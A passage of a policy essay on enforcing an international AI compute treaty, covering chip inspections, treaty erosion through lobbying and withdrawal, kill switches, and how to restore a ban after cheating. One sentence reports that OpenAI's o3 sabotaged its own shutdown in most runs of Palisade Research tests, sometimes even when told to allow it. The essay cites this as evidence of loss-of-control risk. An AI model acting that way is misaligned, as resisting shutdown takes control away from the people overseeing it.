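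The Versailles example is hard to answer because better inspections wouldn't have solved the problem, and it is a good reason to agree on penalties in advance. The case against inspection is weaker when the rule concerns hardware, since an inspector can count the chips in a warehouse without knowing what a model is for. Export controls also depend on finding hidden chips, and enforcers have to find them from further away. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

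The objection about the rule of law is partly right. Under the plan from Scher and colleagues, American inspectors would work inside Chinese data centres, so enforcement wouldn't rely on Chinese courts. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistle-blowers, such as the technician, and their families. But China could veto challenge inspections, so the objection still applies where cheating is most likely.

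Another reply, from Scher, is that cheating would be self-defeating because an uncontrollable superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. Dodge and Hochberg don't really address this point, although they cite evidence that supports the fear of losing control. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it.

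The self-interest argument works only if Chinese and American leaders share that fear. It also doesn't cover systems that a government expects to control, such as a better cyberweapon.

### How agreements weaken

An agreement can also weaken through lobbying, without secret cheating. AI companies have far more money at stake than the makers of CFCs did. Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, and Nvidia's stock-market value at $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, but AI companies probably have much more lobbying power than CFC makers did.

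Under Scher and colleagues' draft, relaxing the limits or making a lasting cut to them requires the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block both. The head of the technical body could lower the training limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the cut would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Since better training methods make a fixed limit less strict every year, a government under pressure from its AI industry could get a looser limit by blocking cuts. It could also withhold money from the inspectors, because the Council's members fund them and have to agree on the budget.

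A new government may drop its predecessor's policy. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. Leaving a treaty would normally take longer. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

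A great power is unlikely to do that voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. As a stronger measure, they suggest kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. The switches would make leaving an agreement much harder, but each country might fear that the other would use its switch in a crisis.

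A long halt would also reduce the number of experts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Many of them would find other work or retire during a long halt. That would slow down anyone trying to cheat, but inspectors would also have too few colleagues who could recognise a forbidden training method. A managed industry would keep producing experts, though some of them might help someone cheat.

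Under a halt, former AI researchers could be paid to stay on as inspectors. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a partial precedent. It kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research to make them less likely to help other countries build weapons.

### Starting again after a lapse

Suppose China finally admits that the warehouse exists. To restore the halt, workers could move the chips to a registered site or cut their power while inspectors watched. Establishing whether there were other warehouses would be much harder. If inspectors find about a fifth of clusters this size, one discovery suggests they have missed roughly four others. Aarne and Petrie propose that a violator could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. They think recovery is possible if the violator hasn't gained too large an advantage.

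Under a managed ceiling, the parties would also have to agree on which level to return to. The violator might have gained better models or experience that it couldn't give back, as Iran did from its centrifuge work, and it might agree to comply only if the limit were raised. But negotiators would have more to offer than under a ban, because they could restore the violator's licences in stages as it opened more sites to inspection. A country returning to a ban gets little except the promise that others will observe it too.

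A collapsed ban can be hard to revive. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014, and years of talks failed to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. A numerical cap might also have failed, because relations between the two countries had worsened so much.

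For AI, much would depend on whether the 5,000 chips had produced anything dangerous. If they had not, a ban would be easier to restore than a managed level, because governments would not have to argue about the correct limit. If they had, nobody could prove that China had deleted every copy of the model. Under a ban, China might then be the only country with such a model, and other governments might well build their own. Under a managed level, other governments might already have something comparable, which would give them more time to negotiate a new limit.
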